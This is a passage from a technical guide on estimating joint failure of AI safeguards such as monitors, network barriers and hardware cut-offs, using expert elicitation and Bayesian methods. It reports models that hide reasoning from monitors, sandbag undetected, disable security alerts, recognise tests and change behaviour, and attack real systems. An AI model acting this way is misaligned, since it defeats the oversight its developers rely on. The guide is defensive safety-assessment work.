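Expert 5, who did best on the median question, scored 0.832 on the extreme question, hardly better than equal weights. Across all eight experts, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.2. A correlation that small could easily arise by chance if the two skills were unrelated, but eight experts are too few to settle whether they are. According to the guide, the experts who were best at judging single quantities were also not necessarily the best at judging dependence, so good estimates of how often each safeguard fails are not a reason to trust someone's estimates of how often safeguards fail together.

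In the worked elicitation, weights of 20%, 70% and 10% for experts A, B and C would lower the combined conditional failure probability from 38% to 26%. Weights of 10%, 10% and 80% would raise it to 61%. The joint probability would change much less, from 7.7% to 6.8% with the first set of weights and to 7.9% with the second.

### Seed questions for AI safeguards

Overlaps measured by testing safeguards on the same cases make natural seed questions. An analyst could ask, "Two language models from the same company judged 560 dangerous actions. Of those that one model missed, what percentage did the other also miss?" The answer is 49%, or about 12% if pattern-matching rules replace one of the models. Because the answer is an ordinary percentage, each expert can give a low value, a median and a high value, and the analyst can use Cooke's original score.

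Yang's figures are public, so they can be used only to train the experts. To score them, the developer would have to measure perhaps twenty pairs of safeguards itself and keep the results private until the session ends. The pairs should range from nearly independent to nearly identical. Otherwise, an expert could score well by answering "about half" every time. The measurements also have to be precise, because an expert whose range ends just short of the measured figure shouldn't be given less weight for what may be a measurement error.

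Someone who predicts overlaps between text filters well may simply know a lot about text filters. In a catastrophe, the shared cause might be a model that hides its fault or a management that doesn't want to believe a warning, and neither would appear in such a test. The developer can check how far skill carries over by asking seed questions that are progressively less like the filter tests:

- overlaps on fixed test cases
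- overlaps when an attacker adapts to the safeguards
- how many models with planted faults get past both the release checks and the monitoring
- how often a second safeguard failed in real incidents that the experts haven't read about

If experts who do well on the fixed cases also do well on planted faults and real incidents, the developer has some reason to use the scores to weight their judgments about more serious failures. If the ranking changes at each step, as it did between the two rain questions, equal weights are safer. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between two sets of scores requires about 29 experts, which is more than a normal panel has, so several developers would have to put the same questions to their panels and pool the scores.

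Even a good result would not extend to catastrophes, because there are no known answers to score against. A developer can report the combined answer under both equal weights (here 38%) and performance weights (26% or 61%), and treat the gap between them as part of its uncertainty when it updates the estimate with data.

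## Combining the evidence into one estimate

Bayesian updating combines expert judgement with counts from tests and incidents. The analyst turns the panel's judgement into a prior, a probability distribution over values of the conditional failure probability, and updates it as cases come in. If each case either is or isn't a double failure, the update takes little more than addition.

### Updating a panel's judgement with near misses

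Suppose a developer has a monitor that misses 5% of agents' attempts to send data out of the company, and a network barrier that lets through 2% of all such attempts. The developer wants to know q, the probability that the barrier fails on an attempt the monitor missed.

Analysts usually use a Beta distribution as the prior for a probability. It has two parameters, a and b, and its curve is proportional to qᵃ⁻¹(1 − q)ᵇ⁻¹. If the barrier fails on k of the monitor's n misses, the chance of that record is proportional to qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k, so

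new mean of q = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

The prior therefore acts like a record of a + b earlier cases, of which a were double failures. Nuclear analysts update their alpha factors the same way.

Suppose the panel's best estimate is that the barrier fails on 20 of every 100 attempts that the monitor misses, with about one chance in sixteen that it fails on more than 50. Beta(1,4) fits both answers and counts as much as five cases. The developer's coded incidents include twenty in which the monitor missed an attempt while the barrier was active, and the barrier failed in two of them. The updated distribution is Beta(3,22), with a mean of 3/25, or 12%, and a 90% interval from 3.5% to 24%. The joint failure probability is

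0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006

or 0.6%. Multiplying the two marginal probabilities would give 0.1%, six times lower.

The barrier's overall failure rate of 2% isn't used in this calculation, but it means q can't exceed 0.02/0.05, or 40%, because the two safeguards can't both fail more often than the barrier does. The panel's prior gave a 13% chance to values above 40%, so the analyst should ask the experts whether they doubt the 2% figure or hadn't noticed the limit. After the twenty cases, that chance is below 0.1%, so the conflict now has little effect on the result.

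It would be a worse problem if the experts had read about the twenty incidents before they answered, because the analyst would then count the same evidence twice. The analyst should either question the panel before it sees the incidents or leave the incidents out of the update.

### Discounting evidence from a different setting

If the incidents come from internal tests but the developer wants an estimate for public use, the developer can count each incident as less than a full case. At half weight, the twenty incidents count as ten, with one double failure. The result is Beta(2,13), with a mean of 13%.

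The analyst can add test results in the same way. Suppose the developer also tested the barrier on 40 planted attempts that the monitor had missed, and the barrier failed on two. Planted attempts differ even more from real ones, so the analyst counts each as a quarter of a case.

| Evidence included | Distribution | Mean of q | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel only | Beta(1,4) | 20% | 1.0% |
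| Panel and incidents at full weight | Beta(3,22) | 12% | 0.60% |
| Panel and incidents at half weight | Beta(2,13) | 13% | 0.67% |
| Panel, incidents at half weight, tests at quarter weight | Beta(2.5,22.5) | 10% | 0.50% |
| Everything at full weight | Beta(5,60) | 7.7% | 0.38% |

Halving the weight of the incidents barely moves the mean, but it widens the 90% interval for q to 2.6–30%. The chance that the joint failure probability exceeds 1% rises from 11% to 20%.

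The weights are judgements, and discounting can't correct for bias. Whatever weight the incidents get, the estimate stays between the 12% they give at full weight and the panel's 20%. If agents in public use face attackers who look for gaps that both safeguards share, the true figure might be 35%, which no weight could produce. An analyst who expects such a bias has to raise the estimate directly and explain the size of the increase.

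### Which inputs drive the answer

The table below changes one input at a time, starting from the calculation with the incidents at full weight.

| Change | Mean of q | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 0.60% |
| Monitor misses 2.5% of attempts, not 5% | 12% | 0.30% |
| Monitor misses 10% | 12% | 1.20% |
| Prior mean of 2%, still worth five cases | 8.4% | 0.42% |
| Prior mean of 50%, still worth five cases | 18% | 0.90% |
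| Prior mean of 2%, worth fifty cases | 4.3% | 0.21% |
| Prior mean of 20%, worth fifty cases | 17% | 0.86% |
| One double failure in twenty, not two | 8% | 0.40% |
| Three double failures in twenty | 16% | 0.80% |

The monitor's miss rate affects the estimate most because the joint probability is proportional to it. The prior matters less as long as it carries the weight of only a few cases. A prior mean of 2% amounts to assuming independence, and twenty cases raise it to 8.4%. But if the experts are so confident in independence that their view counts as fifty cases, the same twenty cases raise the estimate only to 4.3%. The analyst should therefore ask the panel for both a best estimate and the number of real cases it would take to change their minds.

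If the barrier and the monitor had also failed together once without anyone noticing, the estimate of q would change by a third, to 15%.

### Pooling several developers

A developer with few cases of its own can use other developers' data through a hierarchical model. The model assumes that each developer has its own conditional failure probability, drawn from a shared distribution. It estimates from the data how much these probabilities vary, and the less they vary, the more each developer's estimate relies on the others' data.

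Suppose four developers have twenty cases each, with 1, 2, 3 and 10 double failures. The average rate is 20%. If all four had that same true rate, chance would give their observed rates a variance of about 0.2 × 0.8/20, or 0.008. The actual variance is 0.042, about 5.2 times larger. If the shared distribution is a Beta worth m cases, this ratio should be about

1 + (20 − 1)/(m + 1)

which gives m ≈ 3.5. Each developer then uses a prior with a mean of 20% that counts as 3.5 cases.

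| Developer | Double failures in 20 cases | Own rate | Estimate after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5% | 7% |
| B | 2 | 10% | 11% |
| C | 3 | 15% | 16% |
| D | 10 | 50% | 46% |

The developers differ so much that pooling barely changes their estimates. If the counts had been 3, 4, 4 and 5, they would have varied less than chance alone predicts, and the model would give every developer an estimate close to 20%. A fifth developer with no data would start from 20% with either set of counts, but that estimate would be far more uncertain with the actual counts.

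Four developers are too few to estimate m well, so a full hierarchical model gives m a prior of its own. Pooling also assumes that the analyst has no reason to expect one member of the group to differ. In the UK institute's cyber test, one model accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, and an analyst who knew that in advance should have treated that model separately. The developers' records also need to be independent evidence. If all four buy the same monitoring model, they share its blind spots, and eighty pooled cases provide less information than eighty unrelated ones.

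### Finding the worst prior that fits a few beliefs

The panel in the example gave only a best estimate and the chance of a value above 50%, so the analyst chose the rest of the Beta curve. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only the beliefs that an assessor is willing to defend. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of someone who is 90% confident that the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. The analyst considers every prior that fits such beliefs, updates each one with the data and reports the worst result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that this result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one as the assessor states more beliefs.

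Suppose that, before the tests, the earlier developer whose barrier stopped all fifty attempts its monitor had missed believed only, with 90% confidence, that the barrier fails on at most 1% of the monitor's misses. Without data, the worst prior consistent with that belief, meaning the one that gives the highest expected failure rate, puts 90% of the probability at a failure rate of 1% and 10% at a rate of 100%. The barrier's expected failure rate is then 10.9%. After fifty successes, a rate near 100% is no longer credible. The worst prior now puts the 10% at a rate of about 3%, and the expected failure rate falls to 1.08%.

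The worst prior depends on the question. If the developer instead wants to know how confident it can be that the rate is at most 1%, the worst prior puts the 10% probability on a rate just above 1%. Clean cases can't distinguish that rate from 1%, so the confidence stays at 90% however many follow. Reusing the prior that puts the 10% at a rate of 3% would give 96%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that this kind of misuse always leads to unjustified optimism.

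When the record contains double failures, the panel needs to state more of its beliefs. For the developer with two double failures in twenty cases, suppose the panel states only that it is 60% confident that q is at most 20%, which is about what Beta(1,4) implies. The worst prior puts that 60% at q = 0, which the double failures rule out. Only the higher values remain, so the worst estimate is the 40% limit. If the panel is also certain that the barrier does no better on the monitor's misses than it does overall, q is at least 2%, and the worst estimate falls to 21%. The joint failure probability is then about 1.1%, compared with 0.6% under Beta(1,4). The difference comes from the shape of the Beta(1,4) curve, which no expert described.

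Both calculations treat the cases as unrelated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests whose results may influence one another. The worst prior then also depends on whether failures occurred consecutively. This extension would suit incidents in which agents copied one another's methods.

An assessor can also state a belief about dependence itself. Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, start from the assessor's probability that two channels are "not worse than independence". With known failure rates of 5% and 2%, someone who is 90% sure of this can bound the joint failure probability at

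0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

because in the remaining 10% of cases the safeguards fail together at most 2% of the time. The incidents undermine that confidence, however. If the barrier failed on only 2% of the monitor's misses, two or more failures in twenty cases would have a 6% chance.

### A safeguard that may be perfect

Estimating how often safeguards fail together is much easier when one of them is so simple that it might have no design faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) begins with the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it had no faults, so it was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have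 had no design faults.

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it would never fail, however long it stayed in use. Nobody can be certain of this, but an assessor can estimate the probability that the backup is not perfect. Their result is

joint ≤ probability that the main channel fails × probability that the backup is not perfect

If the backup is perfect, the system never fails. If it isn't, the most pessimistic assumption is that the backup fails every time the main channel does. The system then fails only when the main channel fails and the backup is imperfect. We can multiply the probabilities of these two events because the backup's perfection is a fixed fact about its design. A hard demand makes a second fallible safeguard more likely to fail, but it doesn't change whether a design contains a fault.

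The assessor's beliefs about the two channels may still be linked. Seeing the main channel fail in testing might make someone suspect that the engineers misunderstood the requirements, and both channels depend on those. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that a common fault defeats both channels:

joint ≤ C + (1 − C) × probability that the main channel fails × probability that the backup is not perfect

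The last two probabilities now assume that there is no common fault. If C is 10⁻⁵, the main channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the main channel's failure probability and the backup's chance of imperfection were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be only 10⁻⁸, but C would keep the bound at about 10⁻⁵. They suggest that assessors should rarely claim a C below 10⁻⁵.

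C is also the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) avoids estimating it by assuming the worst possible link between the assessor's beliefs. If the assessor is 95% confident that the main channel fails less than once in 100,000 demands, and 95% confident that the backup's chance of imperfection is below 1%, the bound on the expected joint failure probability is about 5%. Nearly all of this comes from the 5% chance that the assessor is wrong about both channels. Greater confidence about one channel alone would lower the bound to the remaining doubt about that channel, so 99.9% confidence in one claim would reduce it to about 0.1%, however good the system is.

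### A hardware cut-off and a learned monitor

An automatic circuit that disconnects a developer's servers when outgoing traffic passes a fixed limit is the AI safeguard most like the Sizewell backup. Suppose it replaces the network barrier, the monitor still misses 5% of attempts, and assessors see a 1% chance that the circuit's design has a fault. Suppose they also put C at 0.1%, for a cause that would defeat both. The bound is

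0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0015

or 0.15%, a quarter of the estimate for the monitor and the barrier. Two thirds of it comes from C, so further proof that the circuit works would help less than ruling out common causes. Parts can also wear out, which Littlewood and Rushby leave aside because it is easy to add.

This bound covers only attempts that the circuit's rule describes. An agent that sends data slowly stays under the traffic limit, so the data can get out even if the circuit works perfectly. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 American Airlines flight on which a monitor treated very fast rolling as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The monitor worked as specified, but the reset it caused blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover.

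A cut-off also has to act independently of the system it backs up. In 2005 an Airbus A340 lost power in two engines because computers had failed to move fuel from other tanks. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer blocked its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. One of those computers appeared to be working but couldn't send commands, so the warning never sounded. A cut-off that staff or software can overrule to avoid false alarms has the same weakness. A manual switch is worse, because the person pressing it may rely on the monitor that missed the attempt.

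The bound is useless if the backup is a learned monitor, such as a language model that judges actions. A monitor that misses 5% of attempts is certainly imperfect, so its probability of imperfection is 1. If the barrier it backs up fails 2% of the time, the bound is 2%, the same as the barrier's failure rate alone. The twenty incidents support a much better estimate of 0.6%.

It is also hard to show that a learned monitor almost never fails. According to *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), if the logic that decides when to intervene is a learned function, assuring the whole system is at least as hard as assuring the function being monitored. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement from a perfect channel to a "quasi-perfect" one with a very small failure probability. This could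 help with a simple device, but three of the four AI judges in Yang's experiment missed more than 10% of dangerous actions.

A developer can instead confine machine learning to one part of the monitor. In an example from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a learned sensor feeds guards that contain no machine learning, because learned guards might be impossible to verify. An AI developer could have a language model rate each action and a fixed rule cut the agent's access above a set rating. Even a perfect rule would let through harmful actions that the model rated too low, so the developer would have to measure how often this happens or include these misses in C.

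### How quantitative AI risk models treat dependence

Several groups now build models that estimate the probability and cost of AI-related harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks an event such as a cyberattack into steps. Experts estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. The method then fits Beta distributions to their estimates and combines them by repeated random sampling.

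Murray and colleagues use a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which, and represent a shared cause as a common parent. For example, attacker skill can affect several steps. The calculation is the same as for cases of varying difficulty, with attacker skill in place of difficulty. They also take all the values in each draw from a single expert, so that if an expert is pessimistic about everything, those estimates stay together. They mention copulas, the linking functions described earlier, for cases where nobody can identify the shared cause, but leave them out to keep the model simple.

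Murray and colleagues still treat an attacker's routes to the same goal as independent unless the routes share steps. This can overstate the risk, whereas multiplying the failure rates of safeguards can understate it. If two routes each succeed 10% of the time, assuming independence gives a 19% chance that at least one works, but the true chance is 10% if both work against the same targets. An estimate that relies on both assumptions could therefore be too high or too low.

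They acknowledge that they don't link an attack's probability of success to the number of people who attempt it, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current models assume their inputs are independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at avoiding detection. Five inputs have ten pairs that could be related, and ten inputs have 45. Estimating every link may add more uncertainty than it removes, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues see as a reason to keep models small. They also found no settled way to combine experimental data, incident records and expert judgement, so the analyst has to choose the weights in a calculation like the one above.

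### Reporting the result

The developer in the running example should report a range along with 0.6%. The 90% interval for q gives a joint failure probability between about 0.2% and 1.2%, or between 0.1% and 1.5% if the incidents get half weight. The conservative calculation gives 1.1%. These figures treat the monitor's 5% miss rate as exact. If that rate came from 50 misses in 1,000 randomly chosen attempts, the true rate is probably between 4% and 6%, which adds little uncertainty to the estimate. A rate measured only in tests could be much further off.

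*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and documenting the assumptions behind each band. With order-of-magnitude bands, the ordinary estimate falls between 0.1% and 1%, and the conservative one falls just above 1%. The developer should report both bands, because the first alone wouldn't show how close the result is to the boundary.

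The range should be reported with the inputs that most affect it, which here are the monitor's miss rate, the two cases in which both safeguards failed, and the weight given to the prior. Knowing these inputs also helps in deciding where to spend money. Halving the monitor's miss rate would halve the joint failure probability if the barrier still failed on 12% of the remaining misses. Improving the barrier on ordinary attempts would not reduce that probability unless the barrier also improved on the attempts that the monitor misses.

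How conservative the estimate should be depends on the decision. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative upper estimates, while rougher figures may be enough for choosing between mitigations. Suppose the developer will let its agents use the internet without supervision only if the joint failure probability is below 1%. The 0.6% estimate meets this limit, though there is an 11% chance that the true value is above it. The conservative estimate does not meet the limit. Twenty more near misses without a double failure would cut that 11% chance to 0.4%, but if four of the twenty were double failures, it would rise to 20%. The developer can wait for those cases, or create similar ones by testing the barrier on attempts that the monitor missed. If the developer would go ahead whatever the results, refining the estimate won't affect the decision.

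## Checking whether the estimate holds for the next AI system

The developer in the running example estimated that its network barrier fails on 12% of the attempts its monitor misses. That figure comes from past cases, so it holds for future attempts only if they resemble the past ones and face the same safeguards. Estimates from component records, near misses, coded incidents and shared test cases all depend on this assumption. Estimates from expert judgement do too, because the experts learned from earlier systems.

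Statisticians usually assume that demands are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each is drawn separately from one unchanging mix. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that an assessor can instead build doubt about this assumption into a conservative calculation. The developer still has to decide how much to doubt the assumption, which depends on what could have changed.

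### When a safeguard or a model changes

Engineers use reliability-growth models to estimate how dependable a program is after repairs. They run the program, fix the fault behind each failure, and fit a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures. The simplest model assumes that repairs add no new faults. If a program starts with ten faults that each cause a failure on 1% of demands, it fails on about 10% of demands at first and 2% after eight repairs, so the average wait for a failure grows from 10 demands to 50.

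Real faults differ in how often they cause failures, and those that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Suppose two of the ten faults each cause failures on 4% of demands, and the other eight on 0.25% each. The first two repairs will probably cut the failure rate from 10% to 2%, but each later one removes only 0.25 percentage points. Someone extrapolating from the first two would expect the third to eliminate failures. AI safeguards may improve even more slowly, because attackers look for another gap when one is closed, as the agents did after OpenAI rebuilt its package service.

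Suppose both of the barrier's failures in the running example came from one outdated list of approved addresses, which the developer has since corrected. If the correction worked, the barrier would now stop all twenty attempts. With the panel's prior, this gives Beta(1,24) and a mean of 4%. If the correction did nothing, the estimate stays at 12%. A developer who is 80% confident in the repair should use

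0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 12% = 5.6%

Counting the two failures as successes would assume that the repair certainly worked. Replaying the same two attempts can't justify that assumption, because the engineers designed the repair to stop them. Variations the engineers haven't seen are a better test. If the monitor then misses twenty more attempts and the barrier stops them all, confidence in the repair should rise from 80% to 93%, and the estimate should fall to 2.5%.

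A developer that replaces the whole barrier has no single repair to assess. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, ask how much the old system's record is worth to someone who believes, with confidence c, that the new system is no worse. If the old system fails with known probability p, the new system's expected failure probability is at most

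c × p + (1 − c) × 1

because a new system that turns out to be worse might fail every time. With p at 12% and c at 90%, the limit is 20.8%. If tests show that the new barrier, like the old one, lets through 2% of all attempts, it can't fail on more than 40% of the monitor's misses. Replacing the 1 in the formula with 0.4 lowers the limit to 14.8%.

Doubt about the replacement matters most when the old system was very reliable. If the old system failed once in a thousand demands, 90% confidence that the replacement is at least as reliable limits its chance of failure per demand to about 10%. Almost all of that comes from the 10% chance that it is less reliable. Regulators already rely on such comparisons. French railway law, for example, requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the one before.

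Even someone who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one can't safely use the old system's probability distribution as a prior. Suppose the old barrier was equally likely to fail on 1% or 20% of the monitor's misses. If we used these odds for the new barrier, fifty successes in a row would almost rule out 20% and leave an expected failure rate of about 1%. But perhaps the engineers' changes would cut a 20% rate to 3% and leave a 1% rate unchanged, so the new barrier is equally likely to fail on 1% or 3%. Fifty successes don't rule out 3%, so the expected rate is about 1.5%, which is higher even though the prior is more favourable.

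A new AI model can also change what the safeguards must handle. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is much better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that some monitors read. When instructions restricted how models could write their reasoning, for example by forbidding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases of moderate length. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 16.1% of them, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. A monitor's miss rate on Sol's reasoning is therefore weak evidence about its miss rate on Astra's.

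OpenAI checked for changes in behaviour by having Astra and Sol each write the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks, with the earlier conversation unchanged. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra probably misbehaves less, but it also reveals less in its reasoning, which the monitor partly relies on. If the monitor were only 47% as likely to catch misbehaviour by Astra as by Sol, these counts would mean that the two models misbehaved equally often.

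### Double failures that nobody records

As with the two filters described earlier, an attempt that gets past both the monitor and the barrier may leave no record. Sometimes the failure disables detection. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering notifications from the monitoring system. Altered transcripts, like those in the July incident, can also hide failures.

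Suppose the barrier held in h recorded cases and failed in k, and that people record only a share s of the double failures. The corrected estimate is

q = (k/s) / (h + k/s)

With 18 recorded successes and 2 failures, and ignoring the prior for simplicity, the estimate depends on s as follows.

| Share of double failures recorded | Likely number of double failures | Estimate of q |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 10% |
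| 50% | 4 | 18% |
| 25% | 8 | 31% |
| 10% | 20 | 53% |

If the developer also overlooked half of the cases in which the barrier held, there would be 36 such cases, and the estimate would return to 10%. The correction is needed only because double failures are harder to notice than single ones.

An audit, such as Anthropic's search of its old test runs, can estimate how many double failures went unseen. Random audits give imprecise estimates when double failures are rare. Suppose 100,000 transfers passed both safeguards, and reviewers read 1,000 at random and find nothing wrong. By the 3/n rule, as many as 0.3% of the transfers, or 300, could still be double failures. Reviewers can do better by reading a larger share of the suspicious transfers, such as those to new addresses, and giving each double failure they find there less weight in the estimated total.

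A developer with two ways of finding double failures can estimate the total number with a method from ecology, in which researchers mark the animals in one catch and count how many of them turn up in the next. Suppose customer complaints reveal six double failures and an audit reveals four, with two on both lists. The audit found a third of the customer-reported cases, so its four cases are probably about a third of the total, which would be about 12. The two lists contain eight different cases, leaving about four unseen. This assumes that the two methods find cases independently. If both tend to find the obvious ones, the lists overlap too much and the estimate of the total is too low.

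A developer can measure the recorded share more directly by planting 40 double failures without telling the people who handle alerts, then counting how many they record. If they record 20, the share is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 34% to 66%. Across that interval, the estimate of q ranges from 14% to 25%, and having only two real cases adds more uncertainty. If the planted failures are easier to notice than real ones, the estimate of q is too low.

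OpenAI tests its monitors similarly, by comparing their verdicts with what a model is known to have done. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately, it could do so without the monitors catching it. The share of such failures that monitors record may be close to zero, in which case no correction to a count of recorded cases would be reliable.

### Systems that recognise a test

Planted faults and shared test cases are useful only if the AI behaves in a test as it would in real use. A system that recognises a test might behave better to pass it, or worse because it believes nothing is at stake.

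In 2025, researchers began systematically measuring how well models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Needham and colleagues that asked nine leading models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The study scored them by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. Also in 2025, Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training.

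Li and colleagues tested twelve newer models on 746 transcripts and chose the questions separately for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than its predecessors. Asking a model directly probably gives an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted, if it answers honestly, which nobody has verified. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly as much as American models within months.

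Other measurements cover how often models notice a test without being asked. The table includes results from Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, and from OpenAI's simulation of coding work. The last row comes from Anthropic's audits, as reported in cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The rows measure different things, so they aren't comparable.

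| What the testers counted | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions a test (Apollo) | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |
| Reasoning mentions a test, simulated coding work (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |
| Awareness of a test shaped a choice (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5: 32% | Claude Mythos 5.2: 43% |

The rate was 0.76% in the real coding traffic that OpenAI based its simulation on, so Astra seems to have noticed some signs of the simulation. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The counts of awareness may also be too low, since Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always express its awareness in words.

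Anthropic's figures show how often a model recognises tests but not how its behaviour changes when it does, as cheema complains. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task saying it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Anthropic tried the opposite on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by suppressing its internal representations of being tested. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for that model.

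But OpenAI found a difference in the other direction. Infobae reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models followed warnings in a test and in similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seemed to matter most. They followed the warning in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that it measured resistance to malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

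A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction. Suppose the barrier fails on 10% of planted attempts that the monitor missed, but the agent recognises half of them as tests and never gets past the barrier in those. The barrier then fails on 20% of the attempts the agent takes to be real, which is the better forecast for public use. If recognising a test makes the agent more reckless, the measured rate is too high instead. Recognition can also make safeguards fail together, as in the earlier example of a system that behaves well whenever people are watching.

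The developer can look for such differences by separating the results according to whether the model mentioned a test. OpenAI did this with its simulation and still found about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra than for Sol in cases where neither model mentioned a test. But the developer can't just discard the cases where a model did mention one, because some models have attacked real systems after wrongly concluding that they were in a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in one of Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

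### An opponent who chooses the cases

Some critics argue that correlation estimates are irrelevant to the most dangerous AI systems. A correlation describes how often safeguards fail together on some mix of cases, and an intelligent opponent can choose which cases the safeguards face. If any attack defeats both safeguards, the opponent will look for it and use it, even if it almost never occurs in normal operation.

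In the earlier example, where a fifth of cases are hard and each hard case defeats half of all designs, two safeguards fail together on 5% of cases in ordinary use. An opponent who sends only hard cases raises the joint failure probability to 25%. An opponent who finds one case that defeats both safeguards can repeat it, which raises the probability to 100% until someone changes the safeguards.

The objection is right that a developer shouldn't use an estimate from ordinary use to forecast an attack. But dependence between safeguards still matters, because opponents have to find the shared gap before someone stops them. Suppose each new idea has a 0.6% chance of getting past both the monitor and the barrier, as in the running example. After 100 ideas, the opponent has a 45% chance of at least one success. If the safeguards failed independently, each idea would have a 0.1% chance, and the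 chance after 100 ideas would be about 10%. Failed attempts may also alert the developer, but this gives less protection if the opponent can practise where nobody is watching, and a very capable AI might work out the gap without trying anything.

Incidents and adversarial tests also set lower bounds. If testers get past the barrier in 12 of 20 attempts that the monitor missed, the developer can be 95% confident that similar attackers would get past it in at least 39% of such attempts. A more capable opponent with the same access should do at least as well against the same safeguards. The July 2026 incident gives such a bound because an AI with the same abilities and a more ambitious aim could presumably have got at least as far.

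A lower bound can show that safeguards are inadequate but not that they are adequate. If nobody gets through in a test, the testers may only have had too little time. OpenAI says its automated auditors' findings depend on their access and resources, and don't show how often the problems occur in real use. A bound also stops applying once the developer fixes the gap it was based on.

The bound for a simple backup that may be perfect holds up better, because it doesn't depend on an average over cases. For the traffic cut-off described earlier, assessors saw a 1% chance of a design fault and a 0.1% chance of a common cause. Even if the opponent defeats the monitor every time, the bound is

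0.001 + 0.999 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.011

or 1.1%. As before, this covers only attacks that the cut-off's rule describes.

### Histories without a catastrophe

People can study only histories that somebody survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes catastrophes look rarer than they are. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the events that nobody could find in their own past. Their examples are mostly natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions.

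In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens in some period with probability P, and people survive it with probability Q. For someone alive afterwards, the probability that it happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the estimate is 0.05/0.55, or 9.1%. The real probability, 50%, is 5.5 times as high, a ratio they call the overconfidence factor. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so they conclude that history can't support any confidence that a certainly fatal event is unlikely.

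Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that survival is itself evidence that such events are rare. Suppose there is a chance P of an eruption in each of n periods, and people survived all k eruptions that occurred. For a given order of events, the probability of that history is

Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ

The last factor doesn't contain P, so once people know how many eruptions there were, they learn nothing more about P from having survived. The best estimate is then the observed frequency, k/n.

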